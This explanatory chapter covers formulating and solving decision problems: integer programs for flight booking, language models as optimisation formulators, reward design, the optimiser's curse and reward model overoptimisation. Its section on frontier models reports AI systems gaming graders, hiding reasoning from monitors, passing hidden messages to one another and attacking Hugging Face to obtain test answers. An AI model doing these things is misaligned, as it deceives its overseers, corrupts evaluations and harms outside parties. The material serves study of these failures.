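However the agent learns what the traveller wants, someone still has to write it down in a form that a solver, the software that does the optimising, can use. A solver needs variables it can set, a formula to minimise or maximise, and limits that the solution must satisfy. A request such as "Get me there in time for the meeting, and don't spend a fortune" has to be translated into these terms, and the solver then applies them exactly as written.

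### The flight booking as an integer program

Suppose the meeting starts at 16:00 and the traveller wants to land by 15:00. Flight A changes planes once and lands at 10:00. B and C are direct and land at 14:00 and 17:00. Let a, b and c each equal 1 if the agent books that flight and 0 if it doesn't. The formulation is then:

minimise 1,164a + 986b + 947c

subject to

a + b + c = 1 (book exactly one flight)

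10a + 14b + 17c ≤ 15 (land by 15:00)

a, b and c are each 0 or 1

The numbers in the first line are total costs in dollars. Each is the fare plus $54 for every hour of travel, the rate implied by the traveller's swing weights. C's total also subtracts an expected refund of $45, based on an 8% chance of cancelling. C has the lowest total but lands too late, so the answer is B, at $986. The problem is called an integer program because its variables must be whole numbers. Three flights can be compared without a solver, but the same few lines would also work for three thousand.

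### Choices in the formulation

The solver can choose only among options that the variables represent. No variable represents a train or a video call, so the solver will never select either, however bad the flights are. Adding variables for the return flight and the hotel would let it find cheaper combinations, but would require more data and a longer search. The variables a, b and c must also be whole numbers, because otherwise the solver would select two-thirds of flight B and one-third of flight C, for an average landing time of 15:00 and a cost of $973. This mistake is obvious with flights but easier to miss with pallets of stock.

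The objective function can add up all the objectives, as here, or keep one and turn the others into constraints. Adding them up requires an exchange rate for every objective, while a constraint requires only a minimum acceptable level. Colorni and Tsoukiàs (2023), in *What is a decision problem?*, describe a client who wants to cover a city of 20 districts with as few facilities as possible. The client tells the analyst that a facility covers the adjacent districts and that any acceptable plan must cover the whole city. Coverage becomes a constraint, and the solver minimises the number of facilities. If the client would have tolerated one uncovered district, the constraint may make the city pay for an extra facility, and the solution won't show that the facility was needed only to cover that district.

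A hard constraint suits things that are impossible or forbidden, such as exceeding a legal limit. It is too strict for many ordinary wishes, which are better represented by a penalty in the objective function. If each hour of lateness costs the traveller L dollars, flight C's total becomes 947 + 2L, and C beats B whenever L is below about $20. L may be in the thousands for a sales pitch, where a hard deadline does no harm, but only $10 for drinks with colleagues, where the deadline wastes money. It is also a mistake to put only a penalty on something that ought to be forbidden, because a solver will choose it whenever the saving exceeds the penalty.

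A short time horizon keeps the problem small and requires less forecasting, but it leaves out any cost that falls after the horizon. An agent that plans only the outward journey might save $60 by flying to an airport from which the flight home costs $200 more. A longer horizon would include the return fare, but it requires guesses about more distant events. It is reasonable to stop extending the horizon when doing so no longer changes the choice.

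The simplest way to handle uncertainty is to replace each uncertain quantity with its average. This did little harm for the refund, but it can fail badly for a deadline. Suppose B is on time nine days out of ten and 200 minutes late on the tenth. Its average landing time is 14:20, which satisfies the constraint, yet the traveller misses the start of the meeting one time in ten. The agent could instead list the possible delays with their probabilities and require at least a 95% probability of landing by 15:00. B fails this requirement, so the agent books A if A is reliable. However, somebody has to estimate all those probabilities.

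If an employer pays the fare, the agent also has to know whose outcomes count. Counting only the employer's money removes the $54 an hour and leads to flight A, while counting the traveller's outcomes as well leads to flight B. Neither version includes the colleague who has to drive to the airport. Adding the colleague to the objective function requires judging how one person's inconvenience compares with another's. A constraint, such as no pick-ups before 7:00, avoids that comparison but protects the colleague only from earlier pick-ups.

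### Errors of the third kind

The two standard kinds of statistical error are the false alarm and the missed effect. In 1957 the statistician Allyn Kimball described an error of the third kind, which is giving the right answer to the wrong problem. Raiffa also warned decision analysts about it in his 1968 textbook. Operations researchers like to illustrate it with a story, probably embellished in retelling, about an office building whose tenants complained about slow lifts. Engineers worked out the cost of faster motors and extra shafts, but the manager put mirrors in the lobby instead. The complaints stopped because the tenants had mainly been bored.

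Better evidence comes from the management researcher Paul Nutt, who studied 168 real decisions made by organisations. Chip and Dan Heath summarise his study in *Decisive* (2013). Only 29% of the organisations considered more than one alternative. In the long run, 52% of decisions about whether to do a single thing failed, compared with 32% of decisions between two or more alternatives.

Nutt did not assign the organisations to the two groups, so the gap may have other causes. A crisis, for example, could both cut short the search for alternatives and make failure more likely. But a narrow formulation plausibly contributes to some of the failures. If the only variable is whether to buy flight A, even a perfect solver can only choose between buying A and staying at home.

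### Language models as formulators

A language model can turn a written description into a formulation and the code to solve it. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in this process. With a syntactic error, the code fails to run or the solver reports that no solution exists. With a semantic error, the code runs but solves a different problem. In a test of one model on IndustryOR, a set of industrial problems, semantic errors were more common. Over three rounds of reflection on its own work, the model corrected 66.7% of the syntactic errors but only 21.4% of the semantic ones. The difference is understandable, since a wrong formulation that runs gives the model no error message to work from.

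The most striking figures come from Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoop*, published in February. They wrote 190 retail problems about what to order and when, typically with three to five products, four to eight periods and 10 to 30 constraints. The constraints interact. A short shelf life reduces the usable stock, for example, which changes when the shop must order, which may conflict with delivery times. A program counted as correct if its optimal value was within 0.01% of the value from a formulation written by hand (or slightly further off, for one family of problems):

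| Model and method | Solver found a feasible solution | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, direct request | 91.1% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, four-stage prompt | 53.2% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, full ReLoop system | 97.4% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, direct request | 72.1% | 22.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, four-stage prompt | 93.7% | 31.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, full ReLoop system | 100.0% | 31.1% |

DeepSeek's score of 0.5% means it solved one problem. The strict scoring doesn't explain the low score, because allowing an error of 1% would raise it only to 3.7%. Under the four-stage prompt, the model has to interpret the problem, write out the mathematics, write the code, and check the code against the description. This prompt helped Claude, but it led DeepSeek to write mathematics that it then failed to turn into working code.

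On easier problems the gap is much smaller. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026), from September, tested 11 general-purpose models on 561 tasks, with these results for three of them:

| Model | Correct | Wrong, although the solver reported an optimum | No optimum reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 512 | 10 | 39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 447 | 23 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 442 | 36 | 83 |

When the solver reported an optimum, Claude's answer was wrong about 8% of the time and Gemini's about 2%. On the retail problems, at least two-thirds of Claude's feasible answers were wrong. So a reported optimum is fairly good evidence that the answer is correct for a short, self-contained problem, but poor evidence once many constraints interact.

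Most of these tests put every number in the description, ready to use. *NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, October 2026) moved the numbers into separate tables and sometimes added irrelevant ones. In some versions the model had to derive a number, such as a profit of $3 from a price of $4 and a cost of $1. In others it had to forecast a value from past data. When everything was in the text, 51% of programs across all models and methods compiled and 23% gave exactly the right value. When the model had to derive numbers, those figures fell to 42% and 8%. With partial credit for near misses, the best average score in any version was 0.77 out of 1.

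Poor forecasts explain little of this. In the simplest forecasting version, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.74 with its own forecasts and 0.73 when the researchers supplied the true values. However, the test probably understates what the models can do, because each had only one attempt and had to answer in AMPL, a specialised modelling language. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero on every set of plain-text problems, which looks more like a formatting failure than an inability to model the problems.

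Models do better when they can run and revise their code. Luo, Xu and colleagues (October 2026), in *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*, tested this with Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. The best average score was 73.3%, from a model that also kept an editable list of its variables, objective and constraints. The same model scored 65.1% when it wrote the program in a single attempt. Larger models would presumably do better.

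Scores on some benchmarks are hard to interpret because the answer keys contain many mistakes. According to a survey by Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, the share of annotations with errors ranges from 15% to 54% across benchmarks, and is highest in IndustryOR. The retail problems are more trustworthy because people verified their solutions by hand, and *Right Answers, Costly Models* also used verified answers. But even when the answer key is correct, a program with half the constraints missing can reach the right value by luck, if the missing ones don't affect the optimum. Missing or incorrect constraints are the most common mistake in the survey, especially constraints that depend on unstated knowledge of the field. Wrong variable types come next, followed by misread numbers and wrong objective functions.

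The mistakes are often confined to one part of the formulation. In *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that, on average, a third of the components were wrong in 100 failed attempts by Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. A reviewer can therefore usefully check a generated program line by line against the description instead of starting again.

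### Testing a program without knowing the answer

A user with a new problem has no known correct answer to check against, so Lian and colleagues devised a test that doesn't need one. The test changes one number drastically, for example by cutting a capacity to a thousandth of its size or multiplying a demand by 100. It then solves the problem again and measures how much the optimal value changes. If the change is less than 5%, the constraint involving that number is probably missing, and the model tries to repair the program. A change of 5% to 30% is inconclusive. A larger change, or a problem that no longer has a solution, suggests that the constraint is present.

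In the flight program, the test would cut the deadline from 15 to 0.015, or about a minute past midnight. No flight lands by then, so the correct program has no solution and passes. If the agent had left out the deadline, its program would select flight C at $947 both before and after the change, and the test would correctly issue a warning.

The test can also raise false alarms. Suppose the traveller accepts at most one change of planes, and the agent correctly adds this as a constraint. Cutting the limit to almost zero rules out flight A, which would not have been chosen anyway. The answer stays at B and $986, so the test wrongly reports that the constraint is missing. Li and Hai (2026) rebuilt the test in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* and found that it flagged 54.9% of correct programs.

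Their alternative tests only for responses that optimisation theory guarantees. For instance, relaxing a deadline can never make the best total worse. Setting a limit to zero counts as a test only if the stated problem would then have no solution. These tests flagged none of the correct programs and caught 56.1% of the main kinds of error. Each audit ran the solver about 25 times, which took a small fraction of a second.

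That guarantee assumes that someone has correctly identified which numbers are limits, costs and so on. In practice, a language model also does this identification, and it makes mistakes. When Li and Hai examined flagged programs that had produced the right optimal value, only 23.2% of the flags were for real structural defects.

False alarms also do less damage in ReLoop than one might expect from the 54.9%, because the system undoes any repair that changes the optimal value by more than 4%. On MAMO-ComplexLP, a set of simpler problems, the perturbation test led Claude Opus 4.6 to correct 11 programs and break two, which raised its accuracy from 75.4% to 79.8%. On the retail problems, the test added nothing to the strict score. Peran and colleagues credit the test with Claude's rise from 22.6% to 31.1%, but Lian and colleagues' breakdown shows that the whole gain came from the four-stage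 prompt.

Wrong coefficients are harder to detect than missing constraints. Suppose the agent counts flight B's taxes twice and enters its fare as $600. Tests that change one number at a time will pass, because a higher fare still raises the total. Li and Hai catch some of these errors by swapping all the data between two interchangeable items, which should leave the optimal value unchanged. If the agent swaps the data between A and B and the program still inflates the fare in B's place, the best total falls from $1,086 to $986, which exposes the mistake.

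But if the agent misplaces a decimal point and values every hour at $5.40 instead of $54, even the swap changes nothing. The program passes, and the agent books A, the 16-hour flight. To catch this mistake, the agent has to tell the traveller what the formula assumes, for example, "I am treating an hour of your time as worth $5.40".

Code can also differ from the mathematics it is supposed to implement. *ORSMT* (2026) describes an IndustryOR problem in which the mathematics and the code each allowed solutions that the other ruled out, yet ReLoop accepted the result.

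### From discussion to diagram

A decision under risk often starts as a discussion instead of a tidy description. In *LAMDA* ("Large Language Model as Decision Analyst"), a language model reads the text of such a discussion and builds an influence diagram, which shows the decisions, the uncertainties and what the decision maker values, with arrows for what depends on what. The workflow then checks the parts and regenerates any that have problems. On a new set of typical decision problems, the workflow led to better decisions than the language model made alone or when prompted to reason step by step.

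The researchers also applied the method to discussions among groups of disease control experts about a hypothetical pandemic. This shows that the method can handle real conversation, but because the pandemic was hypothetical, there was no outcome to check the advice against. The researchers say that people should still review and refine the diagrams. Diagrams help with this because an expert who can't read solver code can still notice a missing arrow.

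### Reward functions written by hand

An engineer who writes a reward function for a reinforcement learning system is also formulating a decision problem, because the function determines which behaviour is best. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight checks for reward functions, applied them to published research on self-driving cars, and found flaws in nearly all the functions they examined. Some of the checks are familiar from decision analysis, such as whether attributes are missing or redundant, and whether the function ranks different journeys as people would.

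Another check, like an interview about risk, uses indifference between a gamble and a sure thing. An invented function might give 1 point per kilometre and subtract 100 for a collision. A car that crashes once every 150 kilometres then nets 50 points per crash, so the function ranks it above a parked car, which scores 0. The engineer may not have meant to accept that crash rate, but the two numbers imply it. When Knox and colleagues did this calculation for published functions, the implied acceptable crash rate was far higher than their estimate of the rate for drunk teenage drivers.

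Such flaws arise partly from the way engineers choose the numbers. The true goal, such as completing a journey safely, may produce a reward so rarely that the system learns very slowly. Engineers therefore add rewards for intermediate steps, train the system, observe its behaviour and adjust the numbers. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this practice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using computational experiments and observations of experts at work. They found that a reward function could work well with one learning algorithm but badly with another, so the experts were partly fitting the objective to the algorithm they were using.

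The experts also tended to judge how good each situation was by itself, although the algorithm maximises the total over time. In the task, a simple simulated world, an agent should eat as much as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Food and water are in different places. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for each step on which the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 if it is only hungry, and 0 if it is thirsty. This sensible-looking ranking can lead the agent never to eat. If a 20-step trip between water and food includes 8 steps in the best state, 2 in the middle one and 10 in the worst, the trip earns 9 points, while standing beside the water for 20 steps earns 10.

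Later researchers have automated some of this work. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots, look at the training results and revise the functions. The revised functions beat ones written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. But people had already supplied the measure of success for each task, so GPT-4 had to find a reward that helps a robot learn and did not have to work out what anyone wanted.

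*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani et al., 2025) addresses that second problem more directly. A person ranks several examples of behaviour, and a coefficient measures how closely the reward function's ranking agrees with theirs. In a study of 11 practitioners, participants picked reward functions that led to good performance 41% more often when they had access to the coefficient. The study was small, and the check covers only the behaviours that someone thought to include, but an engineer can run it before any training begins.

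## Solving the optimisation and the errors it magnifies

A solver can miss the option that scores highest on the objective function, or it can find that option when the objective function is wrong. More computing power makes the first error less likely but can increase the harm done by a wrong objective function.

### Exact and approximate methods

Suppose the traveller has 10 free hours after the meeting and could visit four clients:

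| Client | Hours needed | Worth | Worth per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | $660 | $110 |
| Q | 5 | $500 | $100 |
| R | 5 | $500 | $100 |
| S | 4 | $240 | $60 |

This is a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit. A greedy method takes the visits in order of worth per hour. It picks P, has no room left for Q or R, and adds S, for a total of $900. The best plan is Q and R, for $1,000.

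An exact method is guaranteed to find the best plan. The simplest one checks every combination. With four clients there are only 16 combinations, but each extra client doubles the number, so with 40 clients there are about a trillion.

Branch and bound avoids most of that work. It splits the plans into groups and calculates a ceiling for each group as if the traveller could cut a visit short for a proportional share of its worth. Once the solver has found Q and R, it can discard every plan that includes S but not P, because S leaves six hours, which could add at most $600, for a total of no more than $840. Dynamic programming, another exact method, goes through the clients one at a time and stores the best total so far for each number of hours. But no known method is fast on every large knapsack problem.

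Approximate methods such as the greedy one are faster but don't guarantee finding the best plan. An upper bound on the value of any plan can still put a limit on how far short they fall. Plans with P are worth at most $1,060 and plans without P at most $1,000, so an agent that stopped at a plan worth $900 would know it was at most $160 short of the best.

### Good enough

In 1956 Herbert Simon introduced the term satisficing for accepting an alternative that is good enough instead of looking for the best. If the landing time doesn't matter and the agent accepts any flight with a total cost below $1,000, it might stop at flight B, which costs $986 including travel time, and never see C at $947. That loses $39, but is worthwhile if searching further would take an hour of the traveller's time, worth $54. A threshold of $1,200 could lose more, because the agent could stop at flight A.

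Simon later pointed out that people who can't find the optimum in the real world can find either a satisfactory answer to a realistic problem or the optimal answer to a simplified one. The second option is also a compromise, which is easy to forget when a solver reports its answer as "optimal".

### How far people fall short

Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, measured how much people lose by failing to find an optimum. Twenty participants each tried eight knapsack problems twice, with up to four minutes per attempt. A screen showed the total value and weight of the items they had selected, and they earned more the closer they came to the best possible value. Each problem had 10 or 12 items, according to *Not so smart?*, a later study that reused them. A computer can check all 4,096 combinations of 12 items almost instantly.

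Participants found the optimum in 37.4% of attempts, compared with about 10% for random search. Their answers were still worth 97.4% of the optimum on average, whereas filling the knapsack at random would have achieved 85.3%. People tended to start with the items worth most for their weight, as the greedy method does, and then tried swaps. They did worst when the best answer was far from the greedy one. They also kept searching long after their answers had stopped improving, and those who found the optimum didn't seem to realise it.

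So these people lost less than 3% of the available value by searching imperfectly. But the problems were small, and the screen showed the exact value of every selection. Most real decisions rely on estimates, so even a perfect search can lead to a disappointing result.

### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the alternative with the highest estimated value is usually worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is right on average. Call the true value of an alternative μ and its estimate V. Let w be the winner, the alternative with the highest estimate, and b the one that is truly best. Then

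average of V(w) ≥ average of V(b) = μ(b) ≥ average of μ(w)

Let b be an alternative with the highest true value. The winner is the alternative with the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as b's. The estimate for b is right on average, and b's true value is at least as high as the winner's. On average, the winner's estimate is therefore at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher whenever errors can change which alternative wins.

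The size of the gap is easiest to calculate when all n alternatives are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average error of the winner is then

∫ x × n × φ(x) × Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the density of an error of size x, and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that the other n − 1 errors are all smaller. The factor n appears because any of the alternatives could have the largest error. The integral is 0.85 for 3 alternatives, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100. If the agent's estimates of what hotels are worth have a standard error of $40, the best-looking of 100 equally good hotels will on average seem about $100 better than it is.

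The gap shrinks as the alternatives become easier to tell apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives corrected figures, after a reader noticed a mistake in their simulation. When three alternatives are one standard error apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 instead of the 0.22 originally reported. When they are three standard errors apart, the analyst picks the best one 98% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.07.

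### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the analyst would have expected before making it. If the true values are normally distributed around a mean m, the corrected estimate is

m + (V − m) × prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

When the two variances are equal, the correction halves each estimate's distance from m. If m is zero, it halves the estimate itself.

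Say hotels are worth $100 more than their price on average, with a standard deviation of $40, and the agent's errors also have a standard deviation of $40. A hotel with an estimate of $200 then has a corrected value of $150. On average, the best-looking hotel compares with a typical one as follows:

| Hotels compared | How much better the winner looks | How much better it is |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $48 | $24 |
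| 10 | $87 | $44 |
| 100 | $142 | $71 |

Looking at more hotels is still worthwhile, because the chosen hotel's true value keeps rising, although only half as much as its estimated value.

When all the errors are equally large, the correction changes what the traveller should expect but not which hotel to book. When the errors differ in size, it can also change the choice. Suppose hotel X has only three reviews, so its estimate of $200 has a standard error of $80, while hotel Y has an estimate of $160 with a standard error of $20. The corrected values are $120 for X and $148 for Y.

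One reader commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay that explains the correction, objects that it isn't obvious which prior to use. The choice matters because if hotels are really worth only $60 more than their price on average, every halved estimate is $20 too high. The analyst can estimate the prior from the alternatives. If the estimates have a variance of 3,200 and errors account for 1,600 of it, the other 1,600 must come from real differences between hotels. But this method doesn't correct a mistake that affects every estimate equally, such as a forgotten city tax, because the mistake raises the average too.

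### When the objective function leaves something out

Random errors make the gains from optimising smaller than they look. An objective function that omits something people care about can turn the gains into losses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove this under the following assumptions:

- A person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each.
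- The attributes compete for limited resources, so at the limit, more of one means less of another.
- The person gives the system a fixed proxy objective that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.
- The system keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can be.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any level of utility one cares to name.

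According to the theorem, the system will eventually push the person's utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This happens whatever optimisation algorithm the system uses. Utility falls because, as long as an omitted attribute is using resources, the system can raise the proxy by moving them to an attribute that the proxy includes.

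Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only the first two. Limited attention means that the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. If the site starts with high diversity and well-being, optimisation could go like this:

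| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Halfway through the optimisation, the site has reached the best possible state, and the proxy and utility have both risen. After that, the proxy keeps rising, but utility falls below where it started.

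The theorem doesn't cover every incomplete objective function. An agent whose objective omits refundability can cost the traveller a refund, but no more, because a ticket can't become less than non-refundable. The assumptions also fail if an omitted attribute uses no shared resources, or if gains in one attribute make up for losses in another at a constant rate. And an agent choosing among three flights has little room to trade anything away. The result is most worrying for systems that can change many things over a long time and affect attributes with no safe minimum.

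Listing means as ends can also do damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses rewards learned from people who judge situations partly by what they lead to. In its main example, even slightly confusing means with ends leads to severe misalignment.

### Overoptimising a reward model

Developers who train a language model on a reward model's scores are optimising a proxy for human judgment. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the optimisation gets stronger. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised GPT-3-family language models against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

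They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method, best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, it reaches a peak of 1 when d is 2 and returns to its starting value when d is 4. The divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak comes at about 150 answers. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

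Larger proxy models and more comparisons raised gold scores, although using fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than using none. The larger of two language models gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more.

If the proxy were just the gold score plus independent noise, the expected gold score would follow the same shrinkage formula as the hotels, rising more slowly than the proxy but never dropping. Gao and colleagues therefore think the gold score fell mainly because of answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will favour length even where extra words no longer help.

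Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score, and the formula fit well. Correcting for length didn't eliminate the problem. It is less clear how the amount of data affects it, since *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for this.

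In the 2022 experiment, the gold model's scores counted as the truth, so the results don't measure the error that arises when people's judgments differ from what they want.

### Reward hacking in frontier models

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes many cases from its tests in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. It wrote code that found the correct answer in the grader's memory, returned it, and switched off the part of the timing that would have measured the real speed. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intentions, it answered no every time.

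METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, but in every run of one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. In RE-Bench the model could see the whole scoring function, which may have made cheating easier and suggested the idea. METR also tried adding instructions to one task, with 20 runs for each version. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

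| Instruction added | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

The drop from 80% to 70% is only two runs.

Rogero's review, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also collects measurements from 2026. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, adds figures for coding problems that have no honest solution:

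| Model | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version of MirrorCode, a coding test | Tried to hack in about 80% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible coding problems | Hacked in 45.0%, or 37.5% when told not to |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems | Hacked in 37.5%, or 20.0% when told not to |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs | Looked up a known fix in 63% of its successes |

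These rates are not comparable across tasks. On an impossible problem, a model can only cheat or fail, so the rate will be higher than in ordinary use. The SWE-bench Pro results were judged by another AI model. Looking up a known fix may also be just what a paying user wants, even though it ruins a test of skill. Newer models have since replaced all of these models.

Cheating can make capability hard to measure. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the time a human would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as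 success.

More capable models do not always cheat more often. Rogero compares three studies. Two found that more capable models generally cheat more, though GPT models were an exception in one and Claude models in the other. The third found the opposite. But the worst cases have become more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to find the answers to tests they had been given.

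### Testing the remedies

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect as stopping early. At any given distance, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Distance is also a poor measure of harm. One of o3's hacks redefined the equality test so that any answer counted as correct, which takes only a few lines of code.

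Stopping early works if the developer knows when to stop. In the best-of-n example, stopping at a distance of 2 gives the peak gold score of 1, while stopping at 1 or 3 gives 0.75. The developer can't find this peak from the proxy score, which is still rising there, and so needs a separate check, such as asking people to judge a sample of answers at each stage.

Conservative estimates penalise uncertainty. If the agent subtracts one standard error from each hotel's estimate, X scores $120 and Y $140, so it books Y, as it would after the Bayesian correction. The cautious rule described earlier also took this approach, and it made a reward model less likely to prefer harmful answers. But caution helps only if the model is uncertain where it is wrong. A reward model trained only on good long answers may be confident that an even longer one is better.

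Developers can address that problem directly by collecting new comparisons of the answers that the trained model now gives, training a new reward model and continuing. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance into k rounds adds βd ln k to the gold score under reinforcement learning. With α at 1, β at 0.25 and d at 4, four rounds would raise the score from 2.6 to 4.0. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. New comparisons also can't correct a fault that people fail to notice. Rogero recalls a robot claw that fooled its human judge by hovering in front of a ball it was supposed to grab.

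Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating the proxy can guarantee improvement in their model. At each step, the person has to include the attributes that currently matter most to them, and the system has to change the world slowly enough for the person to react and must not waste resources. Without that last condition, the system could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice in the worst case would be to switch it off at once. Another option is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in a well-chosen proxy is a real gain, but this is hard to do for attributes nobody has listed.

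Reward hacking can be detected and penalised in training, but METR warns that this may teach a model to hack in ways the monitor can't see, and Rogero cites evidence that models trained this way can hide their reasoning and keep hacking. Telling a model not to hack is also unreliable. On impossible computer-use tasks, this instruction cut Claude Mythos Preview's hacking rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Claude Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

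METR suggests fixing the loophole in the scoring function instead of punishing the model for using it. This removes the reward for that hack, but the model may find another. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models had spent more than two months exploiting an internal software system to pass messages to one another. OpenAI discovered this in early July, patched the flaws and continued training. Within days, the models found a new way to communicate through the same system.

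## A complete case: allocating donor hearts

A donor heart is usable for less than four hours, so someone has to choose a recipient at once, without knowing which hearts will arrive next. Current US rules sort adult patients into 68 tiers by combining six levels of medical urgency with blood type and distance. The heart goes to a matching patient in the highest possible tier, and if there are several, to the one who has waited longest.

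In October 2026, Zilberstein and colleagues published an alternative. They asked people what a heart transplant system should achieve, turned the answers into an objective function, and trained a policy to maximise it.

### Asking about the system, not the patient

*Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides et al., 2026) gives an example with two patients. Patient 1 has blood type AB and patient 2 has type O. The first heart to arrive is type O, which either patient could use, though patient 1 would benefit slightly more. The next heart is type A, which patient 2 can't use. If patient 1 gets the first heart, the second is wasted and the total benefit is 10. If patient 2 gets the first heart and patient 1 gets the second, the total is 19. A person who is asked which patient should get the first heart could reasonably pick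 patient 1, and a policy built on such answers would waste the second heart.

For this reason, the October study asked people to compare the yearly results of whole systems, and used the optimiser to work out who should get each heart. Earlier studies mostly asked about patients. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), by Freedman and colleagues, is about exchanges in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. The researchers asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the answers, and used the scores as priorities in a simulated exchange. They called this a proof of concept and advised against using their scores in a real exchange. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out that an algorithm with one pooled set of scores always favours the higher-scoring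 type of patient, even though respondents often disagreed.

For lungs, the US transplant network, OPTN, asked people to compare patients' characteristics using the analytic hierarchy process. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that 196 people took part, spending about eight minutes each. For pairs such as medical urgency and survival after a transplant, they rated how much more important one was than the other on the scale from 1 to 9. One participant objected to that pair, arguing that what matters is how much longer a patient lives with a transplant than without one.

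A similar exercise for hearts drew 702 responses. *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (Messick, 2024) reports weights of 37.4% for medical urgency, about 6% for good results after a transplant and about 3% for a "very nearby" patient. These percentages don't give an optimiser the number of extra deaths on the waiting list that people would accept in return for more years of life after transplants.

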